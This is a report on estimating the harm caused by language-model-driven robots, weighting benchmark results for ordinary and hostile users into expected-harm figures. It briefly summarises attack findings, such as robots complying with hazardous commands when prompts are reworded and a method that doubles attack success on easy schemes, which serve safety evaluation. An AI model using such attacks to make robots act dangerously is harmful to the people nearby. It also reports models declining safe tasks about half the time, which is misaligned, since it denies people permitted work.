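# Estimating the deployment risk of robots that face both ordinary and hostile users

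## What a risk estimate for a deployed robot adds together

A deployment risk estimate is a forecast of the harm a machine will cause once people use it outside the laboratory. Engineers build it from two quantities, how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary that the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes online, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". European law uses the same pair. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the European Commission combines probability and severity when it decides which categories of machine need special checks before sale. It must also consider how often and for how long people face the hazard, both in intended use and in "any reasonably foreseeable misuse". (The Regulation exempts some household appliances, so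 it may not reach every home robot.)

Risk was fairly tractable to forecast for factory robots. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, explains that industrial safety standards assumed an engineer who can map the path of a robotic arm can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. That assumption does not fit a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, because nobody specifies its movements in advance and some of the people who can speak to it may want it to do damage. A risk estimate for such a robot has to combine the risk from well-meaning users and the risk from ill-meaning ones in one figure.

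Companies have begun to sell these machines for the home. Merritt (2026) describes Neo, a humanoid from 1X that costs $20,000 or $499 a month, does simple chores such as unloading the dishwasher, and answers questions through a built-in language model. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X plans its first US deliveries for 2026 and offers remote human supervision for unfamiliar or complicated chores. Robots like this have hardly any record of household use, so an estimator has to work out their accident rate from tests and assumptions instead of past experience.

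### How a language model controls a robot

A large language model, the kind of program that chatbots run on, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In a robot, the model turns a sentence into a sequence of actions. If someone asks a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen (Barez's example), the robot's software combines the request with camera images and a record of the robot's position and what it is holding. The model uses these to write a plan, which might be to go to the sink, pick up the cloth, go to the spill, wipe it, and put the cloth back. A separate program, the low-level controller, converts each step into motor commands. After the arm moves and changes the room, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

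*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a chain. It starts with instruction, memory and observation, continues through a description of the world, reasoning, plan and action, and ends in the physical state of the robot and its surroundings. A mistake at one link can affect all the later ones.

Not every robot produces a written plan before it moves. In systems such as SayCan and ProgPrompt, which *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists among the language-model planners, the model puts ready-made skills in order, and a person or a second program can inspect that order before anything moves. Vision-language-action models may never expose a plan. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual design, in which one component turns camera images into numerical features, a language model combines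 those features with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motor commands. Without a plan to inspect, anyone estimating risk has fewer points at which to measure where things go wrong.

A robot's plan can injure someone even when the instruction is harmless. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who tells a robot to put down a knife and adds that a child is nearby. One plan places the knife on the table, where the child can take it, and another shuts it in a drawer. Both carry out the instruction. Barez makes the same point with a kettle, which tilts and pours the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter that reads only the instruction will miss these dangers because they depend on the situation.

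Physical errors can also have lasting effects. Li and colleagues note that an early misperception can carry through a long sequence of movements and that a robot's actions may be irreversible, whereas a moderator can often catch harmful text before anyone reads it. Skill at planning does not prevent dangerous errors. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model that planned best failed to find a workable plan on 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on about 28%. Every task contained a built-in danger and no physical robot took part, so the 28% measures how often the model failed to plan around a danger, not how often accidents would happen in a household.

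### Who gives the instructions

Cooperative use means instructions from people who want the robot to work safely and use it as intended, such as a resident who asks it to unload the dishwasher. Careless use means instructions that are given without ill intent but are dangerous in the situation, as when a parent on the phone tells the robot to bring the boiling kettle to the table while a toddler is reaching for the cups. Hostile use means instructions or interference by someone who wants the robot to cause harm or break its rules, such as a former partner who still has access to the robot's app and orders it to hurt the resident.

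The knife instruction counts as cooperative because the speaker wants safety and even mentions the child, but cooperative use can still cause harm. Careless use corresponds fairly well to the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of the Machinery Regulation. It is less clear whether that phrase also covers someone who deliberately tries to injure a person with the machine, so an estimator who wants to include hostile use in the total should name it separately.

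These labels apply to instructions, not people, since the same parent may be cooperative at noon and careless at six. The hostile share is therefore the fraction of all instructions that are hostile, which can be much larger than the fraction of users who are hostile if one attacker tries a hundred times in an evening. Exposure is the amount of use over which the estimator counts harm, and can be measured in instructions, operating hours or robot-years. The harm rate of a group is the probability that an instruction in that group ends in a harmful event.

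### Two tests and what they measure

Developers test robots with well-meant instructions and, separately, with attacks. The benign pass rate is the fraction of tests with well-meant instructions that the robot completes without a safety failure. The attack success rate is the fraction of attack attempts that meet the tester's criterion for success.

The benign pass rate and the attack success rate measure different things. The benign pass rate shows how well the robot handles ordinary jobs, provided the test jobs resemble the ones people will give it. The attack success rate shows how often someone trying to get past the safeguards succeeds, using the methods the tester thought of in the time the tester had. Testers choose attack cases because they may work, so those cases don't represent typical use or typical attacks. A robot can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example,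 Barez and his colleagues found that the robots they tested easily rejected openly malicious commands but did hazardous things when the text prompts changed.

Neither percentage is a harm rate. A robot that drops a towel and gives up has failed a benign test without hurting anybody. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robotics company Figure had its humanoid tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and that it completed the whole task in 56% of trials by the company's own count. An insurer can learn almost nothing about harm from the remaining 44%, because an unmade bed and a broken wrist would both count as failures.

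Attack tests have a similar gap, because some count an attack as successful as soon as the model accepts a harmful instruction or writes a harmful plan, though the robot might then fail to carry it out. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate figures for attacks that corrupt the plan and attacks that achieve the intended physical result, alongside performance on benign tasks. Estimating injuries requires the hazard success rate, which is the fraction of attack attempts that end in the harmful physical outcome.

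AI safety researchers often confuse test scores with probabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the proportion of cases passed or failed as their main or only measure. They advise benchmark authors to call this proportion an observed frequency and to reserve "probability" for estimates calibrated to real use.

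### The weighted sum

Calibration to real use means weighting each group's harm rate by how much of the use that group accounts for. Expected harm is the result:

expected harm = exposure × the sum over groups of (share × harm rate × severity)

In symbols, H = E × Σᵢ (pᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ), where E is the exposure and i runs over cooperative, careless and hostile use. For each group, pᵢ is its share of all instructions, rᵢ is its harm rate, and sᵢ is the average severity of its harmful events, in money, injury points or whatever unit the estimator chooses. The shares add up to one.

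A small case shows how the parts behave. Put cooperative and careless use together as "ordinary" use, with a harm rate of 1%. Let the harm rate under attack be 50%, let one instruction in a hundred be hostile, and count every harmful event as equally severe. The combined harm rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or 0.99% + 0.50%, which comes to 1.49%. Over 100,000 instructions the sum looks like this:

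| Group | Instructions | Harm rate | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 99,000 | 1% | 990 |
| Hostile use | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| All use | 100,000 | 1.49% | 1,490 |

The rates are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. At 1.49%, a household that gave its robot twenty instructions a day would see a harmful event every three or four days, and no one could sell such a product. The proportions are still instructive, because hostile instructions make up 1% of use but cause about a third of the harmful events. A manufacturer who reported only the ordinary rate would leave out that third, and one who averaged the two rates without weighting them by use would get 25.5%, about seventeen times too high.

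The break-even share is the hostile share at which hostile use causes as much expected harm as all other use. In this case it is 1 in 51, or just under 2%. If an attacker's harmful event is on average ten times as bad as an accident, the break-even share falls to about 0.2%, and at the original share of 1%, hostile use accounts for roughly 83% of the expected harm.

Other fields use the same sum. Yu and colleagues multiply a benchmark failure rate by the prevalence of the behaviour and by its severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, multiplies the expected number of attack attempts in a year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then adds up the results for each route an attacker might take. The two forms agree because exposure times hostile share is the number of hostile attempts.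 The paper also multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how a developer releases the model. The factor is one for public access through an online service, less than one for restricted access, and can be more than one for freely downloadable models. For a robot, the corresponding factor is who may give it orders.

Chatbot data show how much the weights can matter. Yu and colleagues took the share of requests in each category that one model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse and multiplied it by how often such requests appear in a large collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate and toxicity requests. After weighting, failures on hate and toxicity were about six times as frequent, at roughly 7 in 100,000 queries against 1 in 100,000 for self-harm.

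The same paper also converts a failure rate into an annual cost. For a platform with a thousand daily users, it multiplies about three million queries a year by the prevalence of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the model's failure rate on copyright requests, the chance that a claim is enforced, and a typical damages award, which gives about $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from a safety benchmark. The paper uses a stand-in for one of the other factors because no reliable figure existed, so the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at most. Estimates of robot harm are likely to have the same imbalance, with careful measurements of the machine multiplied by rough guesses about its users.

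### What the figure is for

A manufacturer or regulator can compare even a rough estimate of expected harm with a ceiling when deciding on release, though Anterola and colleagues state that their own calculation informs the setting of thresholds and does not determine release. An insurer needs the expected loss per robot-year to set a premium, and also needs to know who would be liable for that loss. Barez points out that the laws on liability for AI-powered robots remain untested, so liability could fall on the owner who spoke the command, the maker of the body or the developer of the model.

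The sum also helps to decide where to spend money. In the small case, halving the harm rate in ordinary use prevents 495 events per 100,000 instructions, while halving the harm rate under attack prevents 250, which suggests spending on ordinary accidents. If harm from attacks is ten times as severe, those 250 events count as much as 2,500 ordinary ones, which suggests spending on attacks instead.

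The main dispute concerns the fixed-mix estimate, also called a stationary mixture, which treats the shares and harm rates as constants. An adaptive attacker changes both by choosing when, where and how to attack based on the robot's defences. Even a single attacker's chance of success depends on the effort spent, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models it that way.

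The work proceeds in this order:

1. Choose the unit of exposure, the groups of users and the severity weights.
2. Estimate harm from cooperative and careless use.
3. Estimate harm from hostile use, which requires both a hostile share and a hazard success rate.
4. Combine the terms and carry their uncertainty through to the total.
5. Examine how attackers who adapt would break the fixed rates.
6. Model how attackers respond to particular defences.
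7. Decide whether a probability is the right output at all. The alternatives are a worst-case bound, which is a ceiling on harm that holds whatever the attacker does within stated limits, and an access restriction, which is a limit on who may instruct the robot, for which tasks, where or how often.
8. Settle which decisions the finished estimate can support.

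## Choosing units, groups of users and severity weights

An estimator has to define the exposure, the groups of users and the severity of each kind of harm before entering any numbers in the weighted sum. Different definitions can change the estimate tenfold even for the same robot and users.

### Instructions, hours or robot-years

Robot tests mostly produce rates per instruction or per task, so instructions are the easiest unit to combine with test results, but it is hard to decide what counts as one instruction. "Tidy the living room" can start an hour of movement and "pass me the cup" a few seconds. Adrian Wedd's Failure-First project, which documents how AI-controlled robots fail, searched for figures on how often people instruct robots and arrived at 2 to 10 instructions an hour for a home robot, 6 to 20 for a self-driving mining truck and 200 to 700 for a warehouse robot. The warehouse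 figure counts every item a worker picks as an implicit instruction, while the mining figure includes only orders from the dispatch system. The project found no published data for homes and estimated that figure from consumer habits. Analysts therefore can't simply apply a warehouse robot's harm rate per instruction to a robot in a kitchen.

Operating hours avoid this problem, and workplace accident statistics often use them. They also cover harm that no instruction triggers. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act through a physical body, lists local faults beside cyberattacks and unsafe decisions as sources of real-world harm. A humanoid losing its balance while standing idle would be a local fault, and a sum over instructions misses it unless the estimator adds a separate term per hour. Robot-years suit an annual insurance premium but don't show how much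 each robot is used. Over one robot-year, a robot that receives 20 instructions a day gets 7,300, while one that receives 100 a day gets 36,500.

Converting a rate from one unit to another adds assumptions. Failure-First started from a rate of 3.2 incidents per million tons hauled by autonomous mining trucks in New South Wales and converted it to incidents per instruction twice in the same report. The main text assumes 3,600 tons and 10 instructions an hour, which gives 0.0012 incidents per instruction. The appendix assumes 1,000 tons and 30 instructions an hour, which gives 0.000107, about one eleventh of the first figure. The 3,600 tons look like a slip, because the report's payload and cycle time for the truck imply 600 to 1,200. The figure of 30 instructions is above the project's own range of 6 to 20. Listing the original rate and each conversion factor next to the result makes such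 errors easier to find.

The risk from a fleet also depends on whether its robots fail together. *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that robots in a fleet share model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and so can fail in the same way at the same moment. Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fault in a year. The expected number of faults is one, whether or not the robots fail together. If they fail independently, one or two faults in a year would be normal. If they always fail together, nearly every year would have no faults, but about one year in 10,000 would have 10,000. An insurer would want to know which case applies, and expected harm alone does not show this.

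### A share of instructions or an arrival rate

The weighted sum describes hostile use as a share of all instructions. The alternative is an arrival rate, the number of hostile attempts per hour. Converting between them takes one line:

hostile share = hostile attempts per hour ÷ (hostile attempts per hour + other instructions per hour)

Suppose a home robot and a warehouse robot each receive one hostile instruction every 100 hours, or 0.01 an hour. If the home robot also receives five other instructions an hour, about 0.2% of its instructions are hostile (0.01 ÷ 5.01). If the warehouse robot receives 500 others an hour, the share is about 0.002%. The shares differ a hundredfold although attackers are equally active in both places.

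Attacks expressed as a share of use and as an arrival rate give the same total as long as the volume of ordinary use stays the same as when the estimator converted between them. If a family starts giving its robot twice as many chores, a fixed share doubles the estimated number of attacks, although a former partner with access to the app has no reason to try more often. An arrival rate is probably better for homes and closed workplaces. A share may fit a robot in a shopping centre better, since more customers bring more people who might try to make it misbehave.

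Someone who attacks a robot over the internet may reach it while it is charging, so the estimator should measure the arrival rate of these attacks per calendar hour instead of per operating hour. Attempts to break into the manufacturer's servers don't belong to any single robot, so it is better to count them once for the whole fleet.

### Putting each harmful event in one group

If the groups overlap, the sum counts some harm twice. Published sources classify harm differently. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) puts vague or contradictory instructions and deliberate manipulation under one heading, human-factor risks, and adds that these are hard to quantify because users differ so much in expertise and behaviour. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, separates purposeful or malicious harm from accidental harm. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on reports of real incidents,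 lists three intentional mechanisms: harm by design, misuse of AI, and attacks on AI systems. Including harm by design in the estimate requires a separate term, because the intention lies with whoever built or deployed the machine rather than with its users.

Intent can separate the groups if the estimator has a rule for events with mixed causes. Suppose someone who wants to hurt a resident moves a pan of hot oil to the edge of the hob. The resident then asks the robot to fetch the salt, and the robot spills the oil on them. The instruction was cooperative, but the injury was not an accident. One workable rule assigns an event to hostile use if it would not have happened without the hostile person. Of the remaining events, those that would not have happened without a careless instruction go to careless use, and the rest go to cooperative use. Every event then belongs to exactly one group.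 The estimator must also count moving the pan as a hostile attempt, or the hostile harm rate will include the injury in its numerator but not the attempt in its denominator.

Test data can also overlap. Failure-First has a family of attack tests, with 20 graded results, in which the instructions look ordinary and only the physical setting makes them dangerous. The project also drew on its analysis of these scenarios to guess how often ordinary users give dangerous instructions. The scenarios may be useful for either purpose, but anyone who enters the same failures under both hostile and ordinary use counts them twice.

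Logs from deployed robots will record what people said more reliably than what they intended. Failure-First recommends tagging each reported interaction as adversarial, non-adversarial or unknown. An estimator can then calculate the total twice, first counting every unknown interaction as adversarial and then counting them all as non-adversarial. If the two totals lead to different decisions, someone needs to investigate the unknown cases.

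### A broken plate, an injury and a death

Multiplying exposure, shares and harm rates gives the number of harmful events. US regulators convert this number into an amount of harm using the value of a statistical life, the total people will pay for many small reductions in risk that add up to preventing one death. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

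Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2011) values an injury as a fraction of a death. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an analysis of crash protection in vehicles, gives a second set of fractions. The last column applies the 2011 fractions to the current value of a statistical life.

| Injury | US Department of Transportation | *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* | Value at $14.2 million per death |
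|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 0.0028 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 0.0437 | $670,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 0.0808 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | 0.2008 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | 0.6682 | $8.4 million |
| Death | 1 | 1 | $14.2 million |

The second set uses comprehensive costs, which combine lost quality of life with economic losses such as medical care, legal fees and lost productivity, according to *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses. The two sets differ by at most a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the harm rates.

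A group's average severity depends heavily on its rarest and worst events. If 999 of a thousand accidents cause minor injuries and one causes a death, the average weight is 0.004, and the death accounts for a quarter of it. If one harmful attack in ten kills and the rest cause minor injuries, the average is 0.10, and deaths account for 97% of it. A test programme of a few hundred trials may never produce the outcome that contributes most to the average, so the analyst has to justify an estimate of its frequency with other evidence.

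Severity weights also contain value judgements unrelated to the robot. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's in April 2024 and withdrew this guidance in February 2026. If a household robot's risk estimate followed the commission's practice, it would have changed when the commission withdrew the guidance, most of all for homes with small children.

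A single scale can also justify trades few people would accept. At $10 a plate, 1.4 million broken plates equal one death, so a design change that saved 1.5 million plates and killed one more person would count as an improvement. FMCSA's scales have a separate class for crashes that damage only property. An estimator can likewise report property damage, injuries and deaths on separate lines, and use the weights only to compare groups or to choose between safety measures. A regulator with a firm limit on deaths can then compare it directly with the estimated deaths.

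### Testing a published model of ordinary and hostile use

Failure-First published a simple version of this calculation on an undated page, which a later report by the project dates to 15 March 2026. The page links to the project's commercial services. The model compares harm from attacks with harm from ordinary instructions that are dangerous in their setting. The second category includes both cooperative and careless use. The Deployment Risk Inversion Point is the project's term for the moment when harm from ordinary use overtakes harm from attacks.

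The model has two equations:

Rₐ = λₐ × A

Rᵤ(t) = λᵤ × p × (1 − S(t)), where S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Rₐ is the number of harms per hour from attacks, which is the number of attacks per hour (λₐ) times the attack success rate (A). Rᵤ is the number of harms per hour from ordinary use. It multiplies the number of user instructions per hour (λᵤ) by the fraction that are dangerous in context (p) and by the chance that the robot fails to refuse them. S(t), the robot's safety compliance, is the probability that it does refuse after t hours of operation. Compliance starts at S₀ and decays because, on the project's theory, the growing record of the robot's work dilutes the safety instructions it received at the start. These are the inputs:

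| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Attacks per hour (λₐ) | 0.01 |
| Attack success rate (A) | 10% |
| User instructions per hour (λᵤ) | 60 |
| Instructions dangerous in context (p) | 1% |
| Initial safety compliance (S₀) | 90% |
| Time constant of the decay (τ) | 5 hours |

Attacks cause 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 harms an hour. Ordinary use initially causes 60 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.06 harms an hour, 60 times as many, and this rises towards 0.6 as compliance decays. Failure-First's *The biggest threat to robot safety* (May 2026) repeats the 60:1 ratio for a wider audience and adds that even perfect defences against attacks would remove at most 1.6% of expected harm (1 part in 61).

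In the project's second case, attacks cause more harm than ordinary use at every hour of the robot's operation. This contradicts the project's conclusion that ordinary use dominates from the moment of deployment "under any plausible parameter values", which the case was meant to support. The case assumes one instruction an hour, of which 0.1% are dangerous, and the project claims that ordinary use still overtakes attacks as compliance decays. Ordinary use starts at 1 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 harms an hour, a tenth of the attack rate. Even if compliance fell to zero and the robot obeyed every dangerous instruction, ordinary use would only match the attack rate, at 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 harms an hour. Exponential decay never quite reaches zero, so ordinary use always stays below that rate.

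A crossing requires λᵤ × p to exceed λₐ × A, meaning that users must give dangerous instructions more often than attackers succeed. If the owner restarts the robot every few hours, restoring its compliance, the ordinary rate must pass the attack rate before the next restart, which is a stricter condition.

Failure-First later checked how far each input would have to move to reverse the 60:1 ratio. Attacks would have to rise to 0.60 an hour, user instructions fall to one an hour, the share of dangerous instructions fall to 0.0167%, or initial compliance rise to 99.83%. The project takes this as evidence that the result is robust, but it changed only one input at a time. Two instructions an hour and 0.1% dangerous instructions are both within the project's own ranges. If both hold and the other inputs stay the same, attacks cause five times as much harm as ordinary use at the start, and ordinary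 use catches up only after about three hours.

Failure-First searched for better inputs and ended up with an even wider range. It found no direct measurement of any quantity it looked for and described its attack rate as "essentially ungrounded". Its calculated ratios run from 0.005, for a vulnerable robot under sustained attack in a contested area, to 300,000, for a busy warehouse robot attacked once in 100,000 hours. The ratio for a home robot is 15,000, which assumes one attack per million hours of operation, or about one every 114 years for a robot that is always on. A household with a vindictive former partner would face attacks far more often. The ratio depends so heavily on the attack rate that it mostly reflects the estimator's assumptions about attackers.

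The model also gives every harm the same weight. Another Failure-First report multiplies the probability of an event by the probability of harm and by severity, much like the threat × vulnerability × consequence formula of security analysis. It acknowledges that a single ordinary incident may be less severe than a targeted attack. Under the injury weights, if ordinary accidents cause minor injuries and successful attacks cause critical ones, ordinary use starts at 0.06 × 0.003 = 0.00018 death-equivalents an hour and attacks at 0.001 × 0.593 = 0.00059, so attacks initially do more than three times as much harm. With the model's decay, ordinary use becomes more harmful than attacks after about an hour and a half.

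That makes the decay important, but nobody has measured it. Failure-First introduced it in a report that lists "no experimental data" as its first limitation. The project predicted that a mid-sized model would lose half its compliance after 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). The inversion model uses a half-life of 20,000 tokens, or five hours at 4,000 tokens an hour, but mistakenly treats those five hours as the time constant τ. An exponential with that time constant halves in about three and a half hours, or some 14,000 tokens. This mistake roughly offsets the overestimated half-life, so the decay stays within the predicted range.

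In the model, only the risk from ordinary use increases over time. The attack success rate stays at 10%, although the report that introduced the decay predicts that attacks will become easier as safety instructions lose their effect. The number of attacks also stays constant, so the model doesn't account for attackers who give up after a failure or return more often after a success.

Both equations also count every failed safeguard as a harm, and the 10% is an attack success rate, not a hazard success rate. Taken literally, the model gives about 2.6 harms per robot in an eight-hour shift of ordinary use, more than any workplace would tolerate. The ratio would still hold if a similar fraction of failed safeguards led to injury in ordinary and hostile use, but the project gives no reason to expect that.

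In a warehouse where people give robots hundreds of orders an hour and few outsiders can reach the machines, dangerous instructions from ordinary users probably far outnumber successful attacks.

### Weighting severity by the chance of execution

The inversion model has a frequency for each kind of event and no severity. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, work on language models instead of robots and start from severity:

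expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harmful act, given the model's response

They object that the usual attack success rate treats every answer a model should have refused as equally dangerous, although a user can act on some answers in a minute and on others only with a laboratory and rare expertise. They score each request from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) for execution cost, which covers expertise, equipment, time and legality. They define a higher cost as meaning a lower probability of execution, but don't assign a probability to each score. They also score severity from 1 to 5.

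OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b assigned both scores. On 115 requests that people had also scored for cost, it matched the human score exactly 68% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. Harmful requests had average cost scores of 1.35 and 1.13 in two large collections of real conversations, and 1.5 to 2.1 in four widely used safety benchmarks. The benchmark scores were about 1.47 times as high overall, so the benchmarks over-represent schemes that few users could carry out.

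Models also resisted attacks better when the requested scheme was difficult. In the gpt-oss results, attacks with severity 3 requests succeeded 6.9% of the time for the easiest schemes and never for the hardest. An attack method that exploits the weaker resistance to easy schemes raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to a factor of two. On one benchmark, it increased the success rate against a small Llama model from 48% to 74%.

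Chen and colleagues also checked whether the answers were useful to an attacker. With no attack method applied, the Llama model's success rate on one benchmark was 28%, but only 5% of its answers were useful. On another benchmark, the success rate was zero, but 36% of answers were useful. A published success rate can therefore overstate or understate what an attacker gains.

The severity scale would need replacing before anyone used it for robots. Level 2 includes common scams and level 5 covers threats to civilisation, so using the scores as weights would treat the end of civilisation as two and a half times as bad as a scam. By comparison, the US injury weights treat a critical injury as nearly 200 times as bad as a minor one. The formula also leaves out how often people make each request, which the weighted sum needs for its exposure and share terms.

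Execution also means something different for a robot. A chatbot's user has to act on the answer, but a robot can perform the act itself. The attacker may therefore need no strength or skill, and the uncertain step is whether the robot can physically complete the movement. The hazard success rate already covers that step, so multiplying by a separate probability of execution would count it twice. Execution cost still applies to whatever the attacker must do in person, such as getting access to the robot or bringing a dangerous object within its reach.

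## Estimating harm from cooperative and careless use

The weighted sum needs a harm rate for instructions that people give without ill intent, but most published safety scores for robot planners measure something else. Scores can measure how often a robot refuses dangerous requests, how often it finishes safe tasks, or how often it hurts someone or breaks something during safe tasks. Only the last of these is the harm rate for cooperative use. Refusals matter for careless use, since a robot that declines to carry a boiling kettle past a toddler prevents a burn.

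### Refusing a dangerous request

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested planning systems on 750 tasks in simulated rooms, 450 of them hazardous and 300 safe ones as controls. Of the hazardous tasks, 300 gave specific instructions, such as to break a vase. With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious of nine systems refused only 10% of these 300.

Some systems did little damage because they planned badly. CoELA, for example, refused none of these hazardous tasks but completed only 16% of them. To tell caution from incompetence, Yin and colleagues compared each system's success on hazardous tasks with its success on safe tasks of similar difficulty. If a system completes 60% of the safe tasks it accepts but only 50% of the hazardous ones, they attribute the 10-point difference to deliberate failure. For every system, planning failures outnumbered refusals and deliberate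 failures combined. A system that planned better but refused and deliberately failed just as often would therefore have done more harm.

Newer models refuse far more reliably. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks, 1,092 with a single image and 540 with a sequence. In each task, the model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with safeguards, recover from a failure or call a human. Claude Opus 5.5 never approved a harmful goal. GPT-6 Astra approved 0.4% of harmful goals in the single-image tasks and 1.3% in the sequences. Part of the improvement probably comes from the test, which lists refusal as an option, whereas Yin and colleagues gave their systems no hint about safety.

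The same models were often too cautious. In single-image tasks that were safe to carry out as asked, Opus 5.5 chose something other than proceeding 49.2% of the time, and Astra 41.7%. Opus 5.5 got the response, the reason and the next action all right in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of sequences, compared with 55.8% and 57.2% for Astra. In sequences that called for safeguards, when Astra chose the right response and identified the risk, its proposed handling was still inadequate 27.1% of the time.

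All the images came from a video generator and no robot carried out any of the decisions, so these percentages measure judgement rather than harm.

### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

Other tests come closer to measuring the harm rate because they check what happens during a legitimate chore. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks in a physics simulator. In one, a robot has to put an apple on a plate and discovers only after opening the cabinet that the plate is dirty. The benchmark checks each safety condition at the moment it matters, because a check of only the final scene would miss a robot that wiped the plate after putting the apple on it.

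Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, used 243 longer chores, each of which a robot could complete safely. The average scene contained 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. The model received an exact written description of the room, so it could not fail by misreading a camera image. These are some of the results:

| Test | Model | Finished the task | Finished with no safety breach |
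|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Farag and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, no safety guidance | 93.4% | 35.8% |
| Farag and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, with guidance and self-review | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Farag and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with guidance and self-review | 78.6% | 63.8% |

The guidance was a set of worked examples of safe plans and a list of safety guidelines, and the self-review step prompted the model to look for hazards in its plan and revise it. Together they more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's rate of safe completion without any change to the model, so an estimator has to test the exact configuration that customers will receive. Guidance can also reduce task completion. When Lu and colleagues told models to list the risks before planning, the share of safety conditions met rose by 9.3 points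 on average and task completion fell by 9.4.

Testing whether a model can judge single actions is a poor substitute for testing its plans. Farag and colleagues also asked models to judge 1,000 single actions as safe or unsafe. Qwen3-32B, an open model, got 92.6% right, but only about half of its plans were free of hazards.

The rate of unsafe completion can also mislead when a robot finishes few tasks. Yin and colleagues included 50 long chores with a built-in danger. In one, the robot must cook a potato and then water a plant, turning the burner off within two steps of turning it on. A system called KARMA finished 11% of the chores unsafely, compared with 2% for another system, CoELA. But CoELA completed only two chores, one of them unsafely, while about one in seven of the chores KARMA completed were unsafe. An unfinished chore can also be unsafe, since a robot can abandon the potato and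 leave the burner on.

A good rank on one safety benchmark is weak evidence of a good rank on another. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks for software agents and found no sign that the rankings agreed (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026). Their measure of agreement was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

### From a safety breach to an injury

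A breach in these tests is usually not an injury. Farag and colleagues count an open cupboard as a hazard, along with a metal spoon in a running microwave. They also put hazards into every scene, which real kitchens do not reliably supply. The link to the harm rate has three factors:

harm rate = hazards per instruction × chance that the robot mishandles a hazard × chance that a mishandled hazard does harm

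The benchmarks help estimate only the middle factor. With guidance and self-review, Gemini 3 Pro set off at least one hazard in 15.2% of chores. With 12 hazards per chore, that is an average of at least 1.3% per hazard, and more if it set off several in the same chore.

If a home presents one such hazard in every ten instructions, and one mishandled hazard in a thousand does harm, the harm rate is 0.1 × 0.013 × 0.001, or 1.3 per million instructions. At 20 instructions a day, that is about one harmful event per robot per century. If instead every instruction involves a hazard and one mishandled hazard in twenty does harm, the robot causes nearly five harmful events a year. The two guesses differ by a factor of 500, and better benchmark scores would not narrow the gap.

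The calculation also covers only planning. A robot that plans perfectly can still cause harm by dropping a pan, and none of these four benchmarks measures such motor errors. The harm from these errors has to be estimated from trials with the physical robot.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers can avoid estimating the chain of factors by running the robot on ordinary tasks and counting harmful events. They will often count none, but the true rate may still be above zero.

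Suppose the true harm rate is r and the tests are independent. Each test is harmless with probability 1 − r, so the probability that all n tests are harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce at least one harmful event in more than 95% of such test programmes.

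| Harmless tests | 95% upper limit on harm rate | Harmful events per robot-year at the limit (20 instructions a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 73 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.73 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.073 |

Three hundred tests without an accident are compatible with 73 harmful events a year in a single household. To support a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 harmless tests. At one minute each, those tests would take 5,000 hours, or roughly seven months for one robot running continuously.

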